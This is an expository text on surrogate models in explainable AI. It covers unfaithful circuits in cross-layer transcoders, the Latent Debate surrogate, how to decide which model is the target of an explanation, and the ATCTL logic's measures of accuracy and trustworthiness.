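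Olah proposes making the transcoder respond to small input changes in the same way as the target. In the target, the first output depends only on the first input. At the memorised point, the transcoder's first output also depends on the second and third inputs, so the two models respond differently to small changes even though their outputs match. In the toy model, training the transcoder to match the target's responses as well as its outputs removed the memorised feature. Olah calls the work very preliminary and does not expect an exact match of responses to be desirable in real language models.

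*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes another failure, in which a transcoder skips a step of the computation. The LessWrong post of the same title explains the experiment. A hand-built network with two layers takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and answers yes if a differs from b and c differs from d. (These letters are inputs, not models.) Its first layer checks the two pairs separately:

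e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

Its second layer combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a = 1 and b = −1, for example, then e = 1 and f = 0. The output i is 1 only if both pairs differ. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 inputs, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. It learned eight first-layer features that worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. Its circuit therefore implies that cutting the connection between the network's two layers would not affect the answer, but the real network can't compute the answer without that connection.

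Sufficient reasons depend only on how inputs determine outputs, so the transcoder and the network, which agree on every possible input, share all of them. Their mechanisms still differ. In the three-finding example, comparing the neural network f with its surrogate b on all eight inputs would have been enough to correct the reasons. But comparing outputs, even on every input, cannot establish that a surrogate computes them in the same way as its target.

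The LessWrong post attributes the shortcut to the training penalty. A feature that already writes to one layer can write to others with little increase in the penalty. Writing equally strongly to four layers instead of one only doubles the norm used in the penalty, because √4 = 2. Adding a separate feature in a later layer would usually increase the penalty more. Cross-layer transcoders were designed to shorten graphs, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this can hide real steps. On one prompt about capitals, the average path length was 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders for each layer.

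The evidence that real language models are affected is indirect. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Separate transcoders trained under similar conditions had about the same number in every layer. In Gemma 2, graphs from a cross-layer transcoder attributed most of the output to the first two layers, while graphs from separate transcoders spread it across the whole model. Nobody knows the true circuits of these models, so the comparison cannot show which graphs are closer to them.

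One commenter on the post argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. This is reasonable if the goal is to predict outputs. But a researcher may want to know whether a model carries out an intermediate step, and in the toy network the transcoder's circuit gives the wrong answer to that question even on the training inputs.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes attribution graphs as "(partially)" revealing the steps a model took. The qualification matters because the edges of a complete graph are exact for the local replacement model but are hypotheses about the language model until an intervention tests them.

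### Matching structure as well as outputs

Chen, Yin and Toni (2025), in *Latent Debate*, make internal structure part of the definition of a surrogate. The target M produces both an internal structure h(x) and an output y(x), and a *structured surrogate* S has to approximate both:

M(x) = (h(x), y(x)), S(x) = (ĥ(x), ŷ(x)), with ĥ(x) ≈ h(x) and ŷ(x) ≈ y(x)

The targets are language models that judge whether a statement is true. The surrogate takes the model's internal states at the last few tokens of the prompt, from every layer except the final one. It uses the model's own output matrix to convert each state into a preference for "True" or "False", and treats this preference as an argument with a strength between −1 and 1. Two arguments support each other if their strengths have the same sign and attack each other if the signs are opposite.

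The arguments then influence one another in sequence. If an argument starts with strength τ and receives a total influence E from the arguments that point to it, its final strength is

σ = tanh(E) + τ · (1 − tanh(|E|)).

For example, if an argument against a claim starts with a strength of −0.5 and receives an influence of 0.1 from an argument on the other side, the attack weakens it to a final strength of about −0.35. Within each layer, influence runs from left to right across the tokens. The last argument of each layer then influences the last argument of the next. The sign of the last argument in the top layer determines the answer, and none of these steps requires training.

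Chen and colleagues tested the surrogate on six data sets of 500 statements each. The table shows how often the surrogate and two simpler methods gave the same answer as the language model, averaged over the data sets.

| Target | Latent Debate | Average of all arguments | Topmost argument alone, without a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.6% | 80.0% | 87.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 92.4% | 90.8% | 97.2% |
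| Llama-2-13B | 96.6% | 90.0% | 95.4% |

For two of the three models, reading off the topmost argument matched the outputs better than the whole debate did. Chen and colleagues leave this method out of their main comparison because it ignores the model's internal organisation. The exclusion fits their definition, but the case for the debate then depends on the structure ĥ, while the consistency scores measure only the outputs.

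The structure only partly matches the target's. The starting strengths come from the model's internal states, but Chen and colleagues chose the connections for simplicity. In a language model of this kind, a token's state at one layer depends on the states of that token and earlier ones at the layer below. In the debate, tokens influence each other within a layer, and only the last one passes anything to the next layer. Making the connections more like the target's in one respect worsened the predictions. When Chen and colleagues also connected every token to itself in the next layer, as the language model does, the average match for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 84.3% to 58.6%.

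The debate then provides the data for another model. Chen and colleagues summarise each debate with statistics such as the number of attacks and the variance of the strengths, computed separately for the lower, middle and upper layers. They train XGBoost on these statistics to detect hallucinations, here meaning factually wrong answers, and explain XGBoost with Shapley values. Disagreement among the arguments in the middle layers was the strongest sign of a wrong answer.

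XGBoost is the target of these Shapley values, but it is not a surrogate for the language model or the debate. It predicts whether an answer is wrong, while the debate imitates the answer itself, so the bound on accumulated disagreement does not apply. The Shapley values show which figures XGBoost relies on, but not whether disagreement in the middle layers causes the language model's mistakes.

The detector scored an average of 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the same as an existing method that reads the model's internal states directly. Chen and colleagues also tried another way of converting internal states into arguments, trained to agree with the language model's final predictions. On three data sets, this raised the average match with the language model's answers from 86.6% to 93.2%, but the detector's score fell from 0.87 to 0.67. They suggest that training the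 middle layers to agree with the final answer may distort the information that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

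## What settles which model is the target

*Latent Debate* trained XGBoost on data produced by a surrogate, but used Shapley values to explain XGBoost itself, so XGBoost's position in the chain did not determine its role. The target in a pair of models could plausibly be the more complex one, the one that came first, the one in use, or the one somebody asks about.

### Four candidate answers

All four rules give the same target in the most familiar cases, such as the one in the first row of this table, but not in the other rows.

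| Case | More complex | Came first | In use | Asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital uses a random forest. A doctor asks about it and gets an explanation from a tree extracted from the forest. | forest | forest | forest | forest |
| The hospital has replaced the forest with the tree, and the doctor asks why the tree labelled a patient high-risk. | forest | forest | tree | tree |
| A bank trained a neural network to imitate its old rulebook. An applicant asks about the network, and the bank explains it with the rulebook. | network | rulebook | network | network |
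| The hospital now uses the tree, but an auditor asks why the forest missed a patient last year. | forest | forest | tree | forest |

One way to check these answers is to ask which model's behaviour could prove the explanation wrong. In the second case, an explanation is wrong if it misdescribes the tree, but not merely because the tree differs from the forest. In the third, it is wrong if the network refuses applicants whom the rulebook accepts. In the fourth, it is wrong if the forest missed the patient for a reason other than the one given. In every row, this test gives the model in the last column.

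The target can be smaller than its surrogate, even though people usually build surrogates because the target is complex. The naive Bayes classifier for 16 congressional votes needs only 33 numbers, while the decision diagram that Shih and colleagues derived from it has 630 nodes.

Training order is a better guide, because most surrogates learn from their target's outputs. But the bank's rulebook supplied the training labels for its target, and the surrogate in *Latent Debate* needed no training. Whether a model is in use matters because people tend to ask about systems that affect them. But they also ask about retired systems, and researchers explain models that were never deployed.

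People can ask about a model without knowing which one it is. An applicant who asks why a bank refused her a loan may not know that the bank uses a model, but her question is still about the model that made the decision. If the bank used last year's model to refuse her and shows her a surrogate for this year's, the surrogate explains the wrong model, however faithful it is to this year's.

### Agreement has no direction

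Suppose two clinics train models independently on the same patient records. One produces a decision tree and the other a points system, and the two models agree on 95% of patients. Agreement is symmetric, so this figure cannot show which model explains which. A doctor who knows only one of the models could use it to make sense of the other, and the explanation would have a fidelity of 95% in either direction.

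Some measures give different results depending on which model is the reference. R², a common score for numerical outputs, is 1 minus the mean squared difference between the two models' outputs divided by the variance of the reference model's outputs. If f's outputs have a variance of 4, g's have a variance of 2 and the mean squared difference is 1, then R² is 0.75 with f as the reference and 0.50 with g. But someone has to choose the reference before calculating the score, so the choice can't be based on the score.

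A match between the models' internal structures has no direction either, because if the parts of one model correspond to the parts of the other, the reverse also holds. Knoks and Raleigh (2022), in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, discuss the philosopher Durán's demand for a formal connection between a neural network and the surrogate that explains it, such as similarity or isomorphism (an exact match of structure). They agree that explainers rarely state such a connection, but add that without further constraints these connections are "too cheap and abundant", since any two models are similar in some respect.

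### Páez on the role of the user

Páez calls structural accounts two-place, because they relate only the surrogate and the target. His own account adds a third place for the user. He argues for it by asking whether a simple surrogate could be an idealisation of its target, as many scientific models are of the world.

Galilean idealisations simplify a problem until better methods let scientists restore the missing detail. A surrogate with all its detail restored would just be the model it was meant to explain. Aristotelian idealisations keep only the true causes that make a difference to the outcome. Páez thinks surrogates fail this condition too, because the methods for building them can produce many equally accurate surrogates that rely on different features. This is the Rashomon effect that Saves and colleagues describe for emulators. If only the match between the models mattered, nothing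 would single out one of these surrogates as the right representation. Páez concludes that the account has to include people and their purposes.

The argument holds for average scores, but the target still provides a standard for individual cases. Two surrogates that each match a yes/no classifier on 95% of inputs can disagree on up to 10%. On each of those inputs, exactly one surrogate matches the target, and running the target shows which. Purpose matters more in choosing between surrogates that are equally faithful on the relevant cases. A patient may prefer the one that uses features she can change, and a regulator may prefer the one that uses features the law restricts.

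Two of Páez's three main examples show that a model's role depends on how it is used. One is a checklist by Jung and colleagues for deciding whether to detain defendants before trial. It uses only age and previous failures to appear in court, and on 165,000 cases it performed as well as random forests that used 64 features. The other is a rule list by Letham and colleagues for predicting strokes. Both models learned from data, not from another model's outputs, so they began as alternative predictors. They become surrogates only if somebody uses them to explain a forest, and their accuracy does not show that they would be good surrogates.

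For Páez, the developer determines which model represents which by offering the surrogate to an intended user as a model of something else. The user's question matters as well. In the bank example, the developer intended the surrogate to represent this year's model, and it does, but the applicant asked about last year's.

Páez takes a worry about such accounts from the philosopher Tarja Knuuttila. If a model represents something merely because people use it that way, this explains little about how anyone can learn from the model. For example, a developer could declare a coin toss to be a surrogate for a loan model. The developer's intention would give the coin toss a target, but nobody would learn anything about loans from the result.

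Páez answers that surrogates are valuable because they help people use the target successfully and predict what it would do if an input changed. He requires that the surrogate approximate the target's performance to a reasonable degree and that user studies show people can interpret it. The coin fails the first requirement, which again relates only the two models. Páez's account therefore needs purpose to determine which model is the target and agreement to explain why the surrogate is informative.

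### Surrogates as idealised models

A surrogate usually computes its output differently from the target and sometimes gives a different answer. According to the rationalisation objection, such a model can only give a plausible story, which need not contain the target's actual reasons. Babic and colleagues, whose work on health care Knoks and Raleigh discuss, call the result "ersatz understanding". As Knoks and Raleigh summarise it, Fleisher (2022) replies that idealised scientific models are also imperfect and still help people understand, so there is no reason in principle to reject imperfect surrogates.

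The ideal gas law, for example, ignores the attraction between molecules, so its predictions can be badly wrong at high pressure. It still shows how pressure depends on volume and temperature, and readers can learn from the omission that the attraction hardly matters in ordinary conditions. Similarly, a local linear surrogate can give a feature zero weight to show that small changes to it, near the input being explained, barely affect the target's output.

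A feature with a weight of zero may still be important. LIME limits the number of words in an explanation, so a word may get a weight of zero only because others have filled the list. The comparison with science therefore refutes the claim that surrogates can never provide understanding, but it doesn't show that any particular surrogate does.

Knoks and Raleigh side with the optimists on the question of principle, but they also note that scientists who simplify a physical process know what they have left out and can judge when it might matter. People who simplify a deep neural network do not know how it transforms its inputs, so they have no independent way to tell what the surrogate omits. This is a serious problem for claims about the network's mechanism, but less so for claims about its outputs. Anyone with access to the network can run it on thousands of new inputs to find out where the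 surrogate fails, while economists cannot rerun a recession to test a model.

### From one explanation to another

According to Knoks and Raleigh, Páez's earlier work held that black boxes cannot have explanations in the traditional sense, because explanations must be true and surrogates are only approximately true. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher disagree in *What is Interpretability?* (2020), arguing that a network's structure, weights and input already explain its output. In their view, greater complexity makes this explanation harder to understand, but it is still an explanation.

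On their account, interpretation means moving from one explanation to another that is easier to understand. They call the first the interpretandum and the second the interpretans. In one of their examples, a network has learned to output the absolute value of its input. The function |x|, together with the input, explains every output. For positive inputs, it is enough to say that the output equals the input. This simpler explanation is local relative to the first because it covers only some of the same outputs.

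Erasmus and colleagues also distinguish partial interpretation, which can leave the thing explained unchanged, from total interpretation, which changes it too. This distinction helps to identify the target. Suppose a doctor wants to know why f labelled a patient high-risk. A rule from a surrogate g may explain why g gave the same label, but the thing explained has changed from f's output to g's. Before the doctor can use the rule to explain f's output, someone has to show that it also holds for f, or at least that g approximates f well enough for the rule to be informative.

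When two models are otherwise symmetric, this account says that interpretation should run from the one a person finds harder to understand to the one that person finds easier. Erasmus and colleagues point out that understanding one structure does not guarantee understanding an equivalent one. A doctor may immediately understand "at least two of the three findings are present" but struggle with an equivalent table of eight rows. The direction is reversed for a reader who finds tables easier. But readability determines the direction only once somebody has asked for an explanation of one of the models.

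A decision tree can in theory approximate a neural network as closely as one likes, but Erasmus and colleagues note that trees extracted from useful networks tend to be very large. Making the tree more faithful can therefore remove the readability advantage that was the reason for using it.

### Rudin's challenge

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a surrogate. "Explanations must be wrong," Rudin writes, because an explanation completely faithful to what the original computes would equal the original and make it unnecessary. Rudin (2019) adds in a talk abstract, *Don’t debug your black box, replace it*, that explanation models can depend on different variables from the black box and leave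 people more confused.

If the surrogate is faithful enough, one could deploy it and discard the target. The surrogate would then become a target, as in the second case of the table, and its differences from the old model would no longer make its rules wrong.

The claim that a perfect explanation would equal the original model is true of the model's outputs, but not of everything else about it. A decision diagram compiled from a Bayesian network matches the network on every decision, but it doesn't give the probabilities, so a hospital that uses them to decide which patients to treat first still needs the network.

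Many of Rudin's opponents assume that interpretable models are less accurate. In slides on the Philadelphia Fed's website, Rudin denies that there is scientific evidence for a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. On a credit-risk task, she reports an accuracy of 73.8% for an interpretable model and 73% for the best black box. The two models scored 0.806 and 0.80 on a measure of how well they ranked applicants. An interpretable model can therefore match a black box on one task, which is reason enough to try one first.

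Others doubt that this is always possible. According to *Interpretable machine learning for genomics*, intrinsically explainable algorithms cannot solve many interesting real-world problems. It cites an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever technology leads to the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. Whether this argument applies to a given hospital depends on how the two kinds of model compare on its own patients.

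The proposal also runs into difficulty with local surrogates, because LIME builds a new one for each case. There is no single surrogate to deploy, and building the next one requires the original model. Replacing the original also doesn't change the explanation for decisions it has already made. A patient who was misclassified by last year's forest and asks why is asking about that forest, even if a tree has since replaced it.

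*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) responds that interpretable models are approximations too, because they simplify the world just as surrogates simplify other models, so imperfection alone is no reason to reject either. This is fair, but a deployed tree's rules describe its own decisions exactly, whereas a surrogate's rules may be wrong about the model that decides.

Even exact rules may be hard to use. *No silver bullet* argues that explanations people read off interpretable models can contain many redundant features, so these models also need computed explanations. In the meningitis tree in Marques-Silva's survey, for example, a long path hid the fact that two non-medical features were sufficient. Algorithms can compute explanations very efficiently for decision trees and decision lists. Replacing a black box with an interpretable model therefore removes the need for a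 surrogate, but the new model may still need explaining.

### Explaining the model or explaining the world

A question about a model can easily turn into a question about the world. Páez suggests that patients could use the tree extracted from the diabetes forest to make lifestyle changes, since lower cholesterol combined with less tobacco affects how the forest classifies them. Even if the tree is right about the forest, it shows patients only how to change their classification, not how to avoid diabetes, which the forest predicted poorly. Páez acknowledges that such trees do not provide causal knowledge by themselves.

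*Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025) distinguishes a narrow view of explainable AI, on which its methods explain how a model works, from a broad view, on which they can also help explain the part of the world that the data describe. The same run of LIME can serve either aim. A developer might examine the highlighted features to see why a classifier made a mistake, while a biologist might treat the classifier as a reliable instrument and use the features to look for an unknown mechanism.

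Some methods show what information a model uses but not how it uses it. Boge and Mosig describe particle physicists who removed certain physical information from a neural network's training data. The network's performance collapsed, which suggested that it had previously learned to use that information, but the test did not show where the network stored the information or how it processed it.

Using an explanation of a model to support a claim about the world requires new evidence. Oh discusses a study by Klein and colleagues in which neural networks identified type 2 diabetes from images of pancreatic tissue. The best model focused on nerve structures and on two cell types other than the insulin-producing beta cells, which researchers had expected to matter most. The explanations also led Klein and colleagues to measure the distance between clusters of hormone-producing cells and nearby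 fat cells. This distance was significantly smaller in people with diabetes, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index. The claim about the disease was supported by these measurements, not by the explanation's fidelity to the network. Boge and Mosig likewise argue that explanations should be testable to advance science.

*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) measured how far fidelity to a model can differ from success at predicting the world. For each data set, Eshbaugh trained a neural network and a linear baseline on the true values, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's outputs. All scores are R² values.

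| Data set | Surrogate against network | Network against true values | Baseline against true values | Surrogate against true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic curve | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Medical insurance costs | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

The synthetic data follow x·sin(x) between −4 and 4, a curve symmetric around zero that no straight line fits well. The surrogate's low fidelity is a correct sign that it is useless here. On the insurance data, the surrogate closely matches the network's predictions but predicts real costs worse than the simple baseline.

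Some disadvantage is unavoidable, because the baseline is the linear model that best fits the true costs in its training data, while the surrogate also learns any linear pattern in the network's mistakes. But the gap is surprisingly large. If both linear models were exact least-squares fits to the data used for scoring, the surrogate's extra error, 0.11 of the variance in costs, would come entirely from a linear pattern in the network's mistakes. Correcting that pattern would raise the network's R² from 0.87 to 0.98, and training would probably have corrected such a simple error already. Part of the gap may therefore come from the fitting procedure or from differences between training and test data, and Eshbaugh reports no margin of error for these scores.

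The distinction holds whatever the size of the gap, and it matters for Rudin's challenge. A hospital or insurer that wants an interpretable model for its decisions should normally train one on the true outcomes rather than deploy the surrogate, because the surrogate was trained to reproduce the old model's predictions, including its errors.

A second experiment used California house prices. Eshbaugh trained the models on the middle 80% of the income distribution and also tested them on the two ends. The errors here are root-mean-square errors, so lower is better.

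| Homes tested | Surrogate's fidelity (R²) | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-income 10% | 0.29 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Highest-income 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

The surrogate's fidelity to the network was about the same for middle and top incomes, but the network was more accurate in the middle and the surrogate was more accurate at the top. For the highest incomes, the network did so badly that the surrogate's departures from it improved the predictions on average. Those departures are errors in the explanation if the target is the network, but many of them are corrections if the target is the housing market.

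### What context does not decide

The person asking determines which model an explanation has to be about, and whether the question concerns a model at all. Their purpose also affects which inputs matter and how closely the surrogate must match the target. Once these choices are explicit, the surrogate's faithfulness is a matter of fact.

Suppose a tree agrees with a forest on 920 of 1,000 test patients. Its fidelity on those patients is 92%. A developer looking for a faulty feature may find this enough. A patient may care more about whether the tree's rule holds for the forest in her own case, and running the forest on her record and on altered versions of it can reveal whether the rule fails. The developer and the patient can reasonably set different standards, but their purposes don't change the tree's fidelity on the test patients.

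## A logic with one target and several explainers

In 2021, Termine and colleagues built the two roles into a formal logic called ATCTL. It is used for model checking, in which a program tests whether a system has a stated property. An existing language, Probabilistic Computation Tree Logic, can express properties such as "the system will reach a safe state with probability at least 0.99". ATCTL adds statements about explainers, such as "explainer e has an accuracy of at least 0.75 for a given property of the target".

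### Markov chains

The logic describes every model as a discrete-time Markov chain, a system that moves in steps between a fixed set of states. A table gives the probability of each move. These probabilities depend only on the current state, not on earlier states or on the number of steps taken.

Suppose a loan application is pending. At each step it stays pending with probability 0.5, is approved with probability 0.3 or is refused with probability 0.2, and both decisions are final. Let h be the hitting probability of approval, which is the probability that the application is eventually approved. Then h = 0.5h + 0.3, so h = 0.6. If refusal were impossible and approval had a probability of 0.5 at each step, the equation would be h = 0.5h + 0.5, and h would be 1. The applicant might still wait a long time, but the probability of waiting forever would be zero.

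A state is *surely reachable* if its hitting probability is 1. The starting state always counts as reached. States have labels, such as "approved", and a property φ can be a single label or a longer statement about what the chain will do later.

### The Target-Explanans System

The logic evaluates its statements in a structure called a Target-Explanans System ("explanans" is Latin for what does the explaining). This structure contains one target M and a non-empty set E of explainers that does not include M. Each model has its own table of moves, starting probabilities and labels, but all share the same states.

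Sharing states makes the models easy to compare, but it also restricts the explainers. The Bayesian network that Harradon and colleagues built had variables for a head or a pair of feet, while its target was a network of neurons. Putting the two into one structure would require describing both with a common set of states, and the comparison would then depend on that description.

For each model i, a property φ and a starting state s determine a set Φᵢ. It contains the states that satisfy φ in model i and that model i surely reaches from s. Two measures compare the explainer's set with the target's:

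accuracy of e = |Φ_M ∩ Φₑ| / |Φ_M ∪ Φₑ|

trustworthiness of e = |Φ_M ∩ Φₑ| / |Φₑ|

Accuracy is the number of states the two sets share divided by the number in their union (the Jaccard index). Trustworthiness is the number of shared states divided by the number in the explainer's set. If the target's set is {1, 2, 3, 4} and the explainer's is {3, 4, 5}, the sets share two of five states, so the accuracy is 2/5. The explainer's set has three states, so the trustworthiness is 2/3.

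"Accuracy" here is a relation between an explainer and its target. It does not depend on the true answers, so an explainer can have an accuracy of 1 for a target that is always wrong. It resembles fidelity in this respect, but compares sets of states instead of outputs.

The union is at least as large as the explainer's set, so accuracy never exceeds trustworthiness unless both sets are empty. An explainer with an accuracy of 0.75 therefore has a trustworthiness of at least 0.75. But high trustworthiness does not guarantee high accuracy. An explainer whose set is {3} has a trustworthiness of 1 and an accuracy of 1/4, because everything in its set is true of the target but the set omits most of what the target does.

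The logic also defines accuracy and trustworthiness for groups of explainers. The *common* versions use the union of the explainers' sets, and the *distributed* versions use their intersection. The table adds another explainer, with the set {1, 2, 3}, to the example.

| Explainer | Set | Accuracy | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ | {3, 4, 5} | 2/5 | 2/3 |
| e₂ | {1, 2, 3} | 3/4 | 1 |
| both, common | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} | 4/5 | 4/5 |
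| both, distributed | {3} | 1/4 | 1 |

Pooling the sets gives higher accuracy than either explainer alone. Although e₁ is a poor explainer by itself, it contributes state 4, which e₂ misses.

### A decision tree as the opaque model

The paper's example is a classifier that predicts whether a patient might develop schizophrenia, based on gender, genetic disposition and other psychiatric disorders. The target is a probabilistic decision tree, which Termine and colleagues classify as opaque but comprehensible, and the explainer might be a rule-based system. Bastani and colleagues had used a decision tree in the opposite role, as the readable substitute for a random forest.

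Both chains have sixteen states, s₀ to s₁₅. The patient starts in s₀ as a man with a genetic disposition and other psychiatric disorders but without schizophrenia. The property φ is that the chain will reach a state labelled "schizophrenic" with probability 1. Only s₁₂ has this label. (The paper attaches the label for "male" to s₁₂ alone, which must be a misprint, since s₀ is male too.) The two tables of moves differ in only two rows:

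| From | Target moves to | Explainer moves to |
|---|---|---|
| s₂ | s₆ (1) | s₂ (0.5), s₆ (0.5) |
| s₆ | s₁₁ (0.5), s₁₂ (0.5) | s₂ (0.5), s₁₁ (0.25), s₁₂ (0.25) |

From any starting state, the target eventually moves only among s₆, s₁₁ and s₁₂, and the explainer only among those three states and s₂. Both surely reach s₁₂ from every state, so all sixteen states satisfy φ in both models, and the two sets differ only because of sure reachability. Starting from s₀, the target's set is {s₀, s₆, s₁₁, s₁₂} and the explainer's is {s₀, s₂, s₆, s₁₁, s₁₂}. The accuracy is 4/5, which meets the paper's threshold of 0.75.

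The two models give the same prediction from every starting state, so their fidelity on that prediction is 100%. The accuracy is lower because the logic also compares the states along the way. This supports the case for looking beyond outputs, which was the reason for building the logic. But the measure is coarse. The target passes through s₂ in a third of all runs from s₀, yet s₂ counts as a complete miss because its hitting probability is below 1.

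The score also depends on how the user phrases the property and on the starting state. If φ is just the label "schizophrenic", both sets shrink to {s₁₂} and the accuracy rises to 1, although the models have not changed. With the original property, the accuracy is 1 from s₂ and 3/4 from s₁₂.

In the example, the paper's verbal definition of trustworthiness also gives a different value from its formula. The verbal definition is the probability that the target will eventually reach a state satisfying φ, given that the explainer surely does. This probability is 1, because the target satisfies φ from the start. The formula gives 4/5 because it counts the states in the explainer's set equally and calculates what share of them the target surely reaches too. That share is a different quantity from the probability of an event in a run of the target.

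### What a check costs

The algorithm finds the surely reachable states by solving a set of linear equations for each candidate state. Termine and colleagues show that the total time grows polynomially with the number of states. For a check at one starting state, it also grows in proportion to the number of explainers.

The number of states can be very large. If each state were a combination of the 16 congressional votes from earlier examples, each model's table would have about 4.3 billion entries, one for every ordered pair of states. So a method that is fast relative to the number of states can still be impractical for a classifier of moderate size.

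A modeller who knows the target's algorithm can derive its chain from the algorithm's structure. For a full black box, Termine and colleagues suggest estimating the table from a large number of observed inputs and outputs. M is then a model fitted to the system's behaviour, much as a surrogate would be, and the explainer's accuracy is its agreement with M. Termine and colleagues acknowledge a "slight abuse of terminology" in calling M the target system. This matters when M is only an estimate, because an explainer can match M perfectly and still be wrong about the system.

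Estimation is especially risky when the definition requires a probability of exactly 1. Suppose the real system reaches a state in 99.9% of runs. That state is not surely reachable, but there is about a 37% chance that 1,000 observed runs all reach it, in which case the estimated chain may wrongly include the state in Φ_M.

The strict cut-off can also give misleading scores when the chains are known exactly. Suppose a target refuses a loan with probability 0.99 and otherwise approves it, while the explainer refuses with probability 0.01. Neither refuses with certainty, so both sets are empty for the property "refused". The paper defines accuracy as 1 if both sets are empty and trustworthiness as 0 if the explainer's set is empty. The explainer therefore has perfect accuracy and no trustworthiness, although it predicts nearly the opposite of the target.

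A user can avoid this result by writing the probability into the property. For the property "refusal will follow with probability at least 0.9", the target's set contains the starting state, the explainer's set is empty, and the accuracy is 0. The logic can express the difference between the two models, but only if the user already suspects where they differ.

### Exchanging the roles

Any explainer in a Target-Explanans System could be the target of another one, because both are Markov chains over the same states. Exchanging the roles in the small example gives these results:

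| Target's set | Explainer's set | Accuracy | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3, 4} | {3, 4, 5} | 2/5 | 2/3 |
| {3, 4, 5} | {1, 2, 3, 4} | 2/5 | 1/2 |

Accuracy stays the same because the overlap and the union do not depend on the order of the two sets. Trustworthiness changes because its denominator is the explainer's set, which now has four states instead of three. In the schizophrenia example, accuracy is 4/5 in either direction. The rule-based system's trustworthiness is 4/5 when it explains the tree, and the tree's would be 1 if it explained the rule-based system.

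The asymmetry of trustworthiness, like that of R², cannot settle which model should explain the other, because it reflects only the sizes of the sets. The overlap is the same in both directions, so the model with the smaller set always scores at least as high as the other when used as the explainer. In the schizophrenia example, the smaller set belongs to the supposedly opaque tree.

A model's formal type does not make it a target. The definitions set no condition on transparency, although Termine and colleagues describe the explainers as transparent and say in a footnote that people usually consider an explainer more transparent than its target. A deep neural network could be in E and a three-line rule could be M, provided that both can be described as Markov chains over the same states.

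The condition that M is not in E prevents a model from being both target and explainer in one structure, but the same model can be the target in one structure and an explainer in another. If a random forest b explains a neural network f, and rules r explain b, two structures are needed, one with f as the target and b as the explainer, and another with b as the target and r as the explainer. A single structure with f as M and both b and r in E would compare each of them with f, but not r with b. Nesting statements does not remove the need for a second structure, because accuracy and trustworthiness apply only to properties of single models, not to other statements about accuracy or trustworthiness.

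Scores from the two structures combine differently. For the same states, property and starting point, one minus the Jaccard index behaves like a distance, so if b's accuracy for f and r's accuracy for b are both 0.9, r's accuracy for f is at least 0.8. Trustworthiness has no such guarantee. Suppose f's set is {1, …, 9}, b's is {1, …, 10} and r's is {10}. Then b's trustworthiness for f is 0.9 and r's trustworthiness for b is 1, but r's trustworthiness for f is 0, because the only state r reports is the one b got wrong.

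### Whether the explainers can be explained

In their introduction, Termine and colleagues write that a trustworthy explainer should agree with the target and that its own behaviour should also be explainable. The formal definition omits the second requirement, since it uses only Φ_M and Φₑ, and neither set contains information about whether a person can follow e.

An exact copy of the target would be just as opaque, yet it would have an accuracy and trustworthiness of 1 whenever the target's set is not empty. If the structure identifies each model with its chain, as the paper's notation suggests, the condition that M is not in E excludes the copy. The condition would still allow a slightly altered copy, which could score higher than every readable explainer. A rule that anyone can follow has a trustworthiness of 0 if the only state it surely reaches is one that the target does not surely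 reach.

Adding a further structure, in which e is the target and another model e′ explains it, would not be enough to express the demand. The model e′ would need an explanation too, and an exact or nearly exact copy of e would again score well. The sequence can end only at a model that somebody understands without further help, and this requires a condition on transparency. The 2021 paper lists operators for a system's transparency to its stakeholders as future work.

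Termine takes up that plan in the doctoral thesis *Probabilistic Model Checking with Markov Models Semantics*, extending ATCTL to Ex-PCTL, a logic that treats transparency as a property to specify and check alongside accuracy and trustworthiness. Termine also calls the explainers "surrogate models", so the later terminology matches that of the wider literature on post-hoc explanation.

### Transparent to whom, and for what

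In *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, Facchini and Termine criticise the habit of treating linear models, rules and decision trees as transparent, and neural networks as opaque, in all circumstances. If they are right, a condition on transparency cannot simply mark some kinds of model as readable. Many researchers in explainable AI are computer scientists who want to inspect a system's internal workings and check its reliability, which is easier with simple symbolic models, but other users have other purposes.

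Their best example comes from research on human vision. Some neuroscientists regard deep neural networks as more transparent than rule-based models, because the networks show how an architecture that works somewhat like the brain could carry out high-level visual processes. For these researchers, a neural network might be the right explainer for a rule-based model. It is therefore useful that the Target-Explanans System allows any kind of model in either role, but the system does not represent the user whose needs would justify the choice.

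Facchini and Termine distinguish three kinds of opacity, according to what the user lacks:

| Kind | What the user lacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access opacity | knowledge of the training data, the training procedure or the workings of the learned model | a company keeps its training data secret |
| Link opacity | information about the causes, mechanisms or laws behind the phenomenon that the model predicts | a model predicts a disease without showing how mutations cause it |
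| Semantic opacity | a meaning for the information the model stores or for its steps of inference | a network's parameters are available but stand for nothing recognisable |

None of these kinds logically implies another, although one may cause another in practice. A surrogate can therefore reduce one and leave the rest unchanged. A small decision tree extracted from a neural network may let a molecular biologist see how the network sorts patients. But Facchini and Termine point out that a biologist who wants to know how mutations lead to a disease may find a decision tree as opaque as a neural network, since neither reveals the mechanism.

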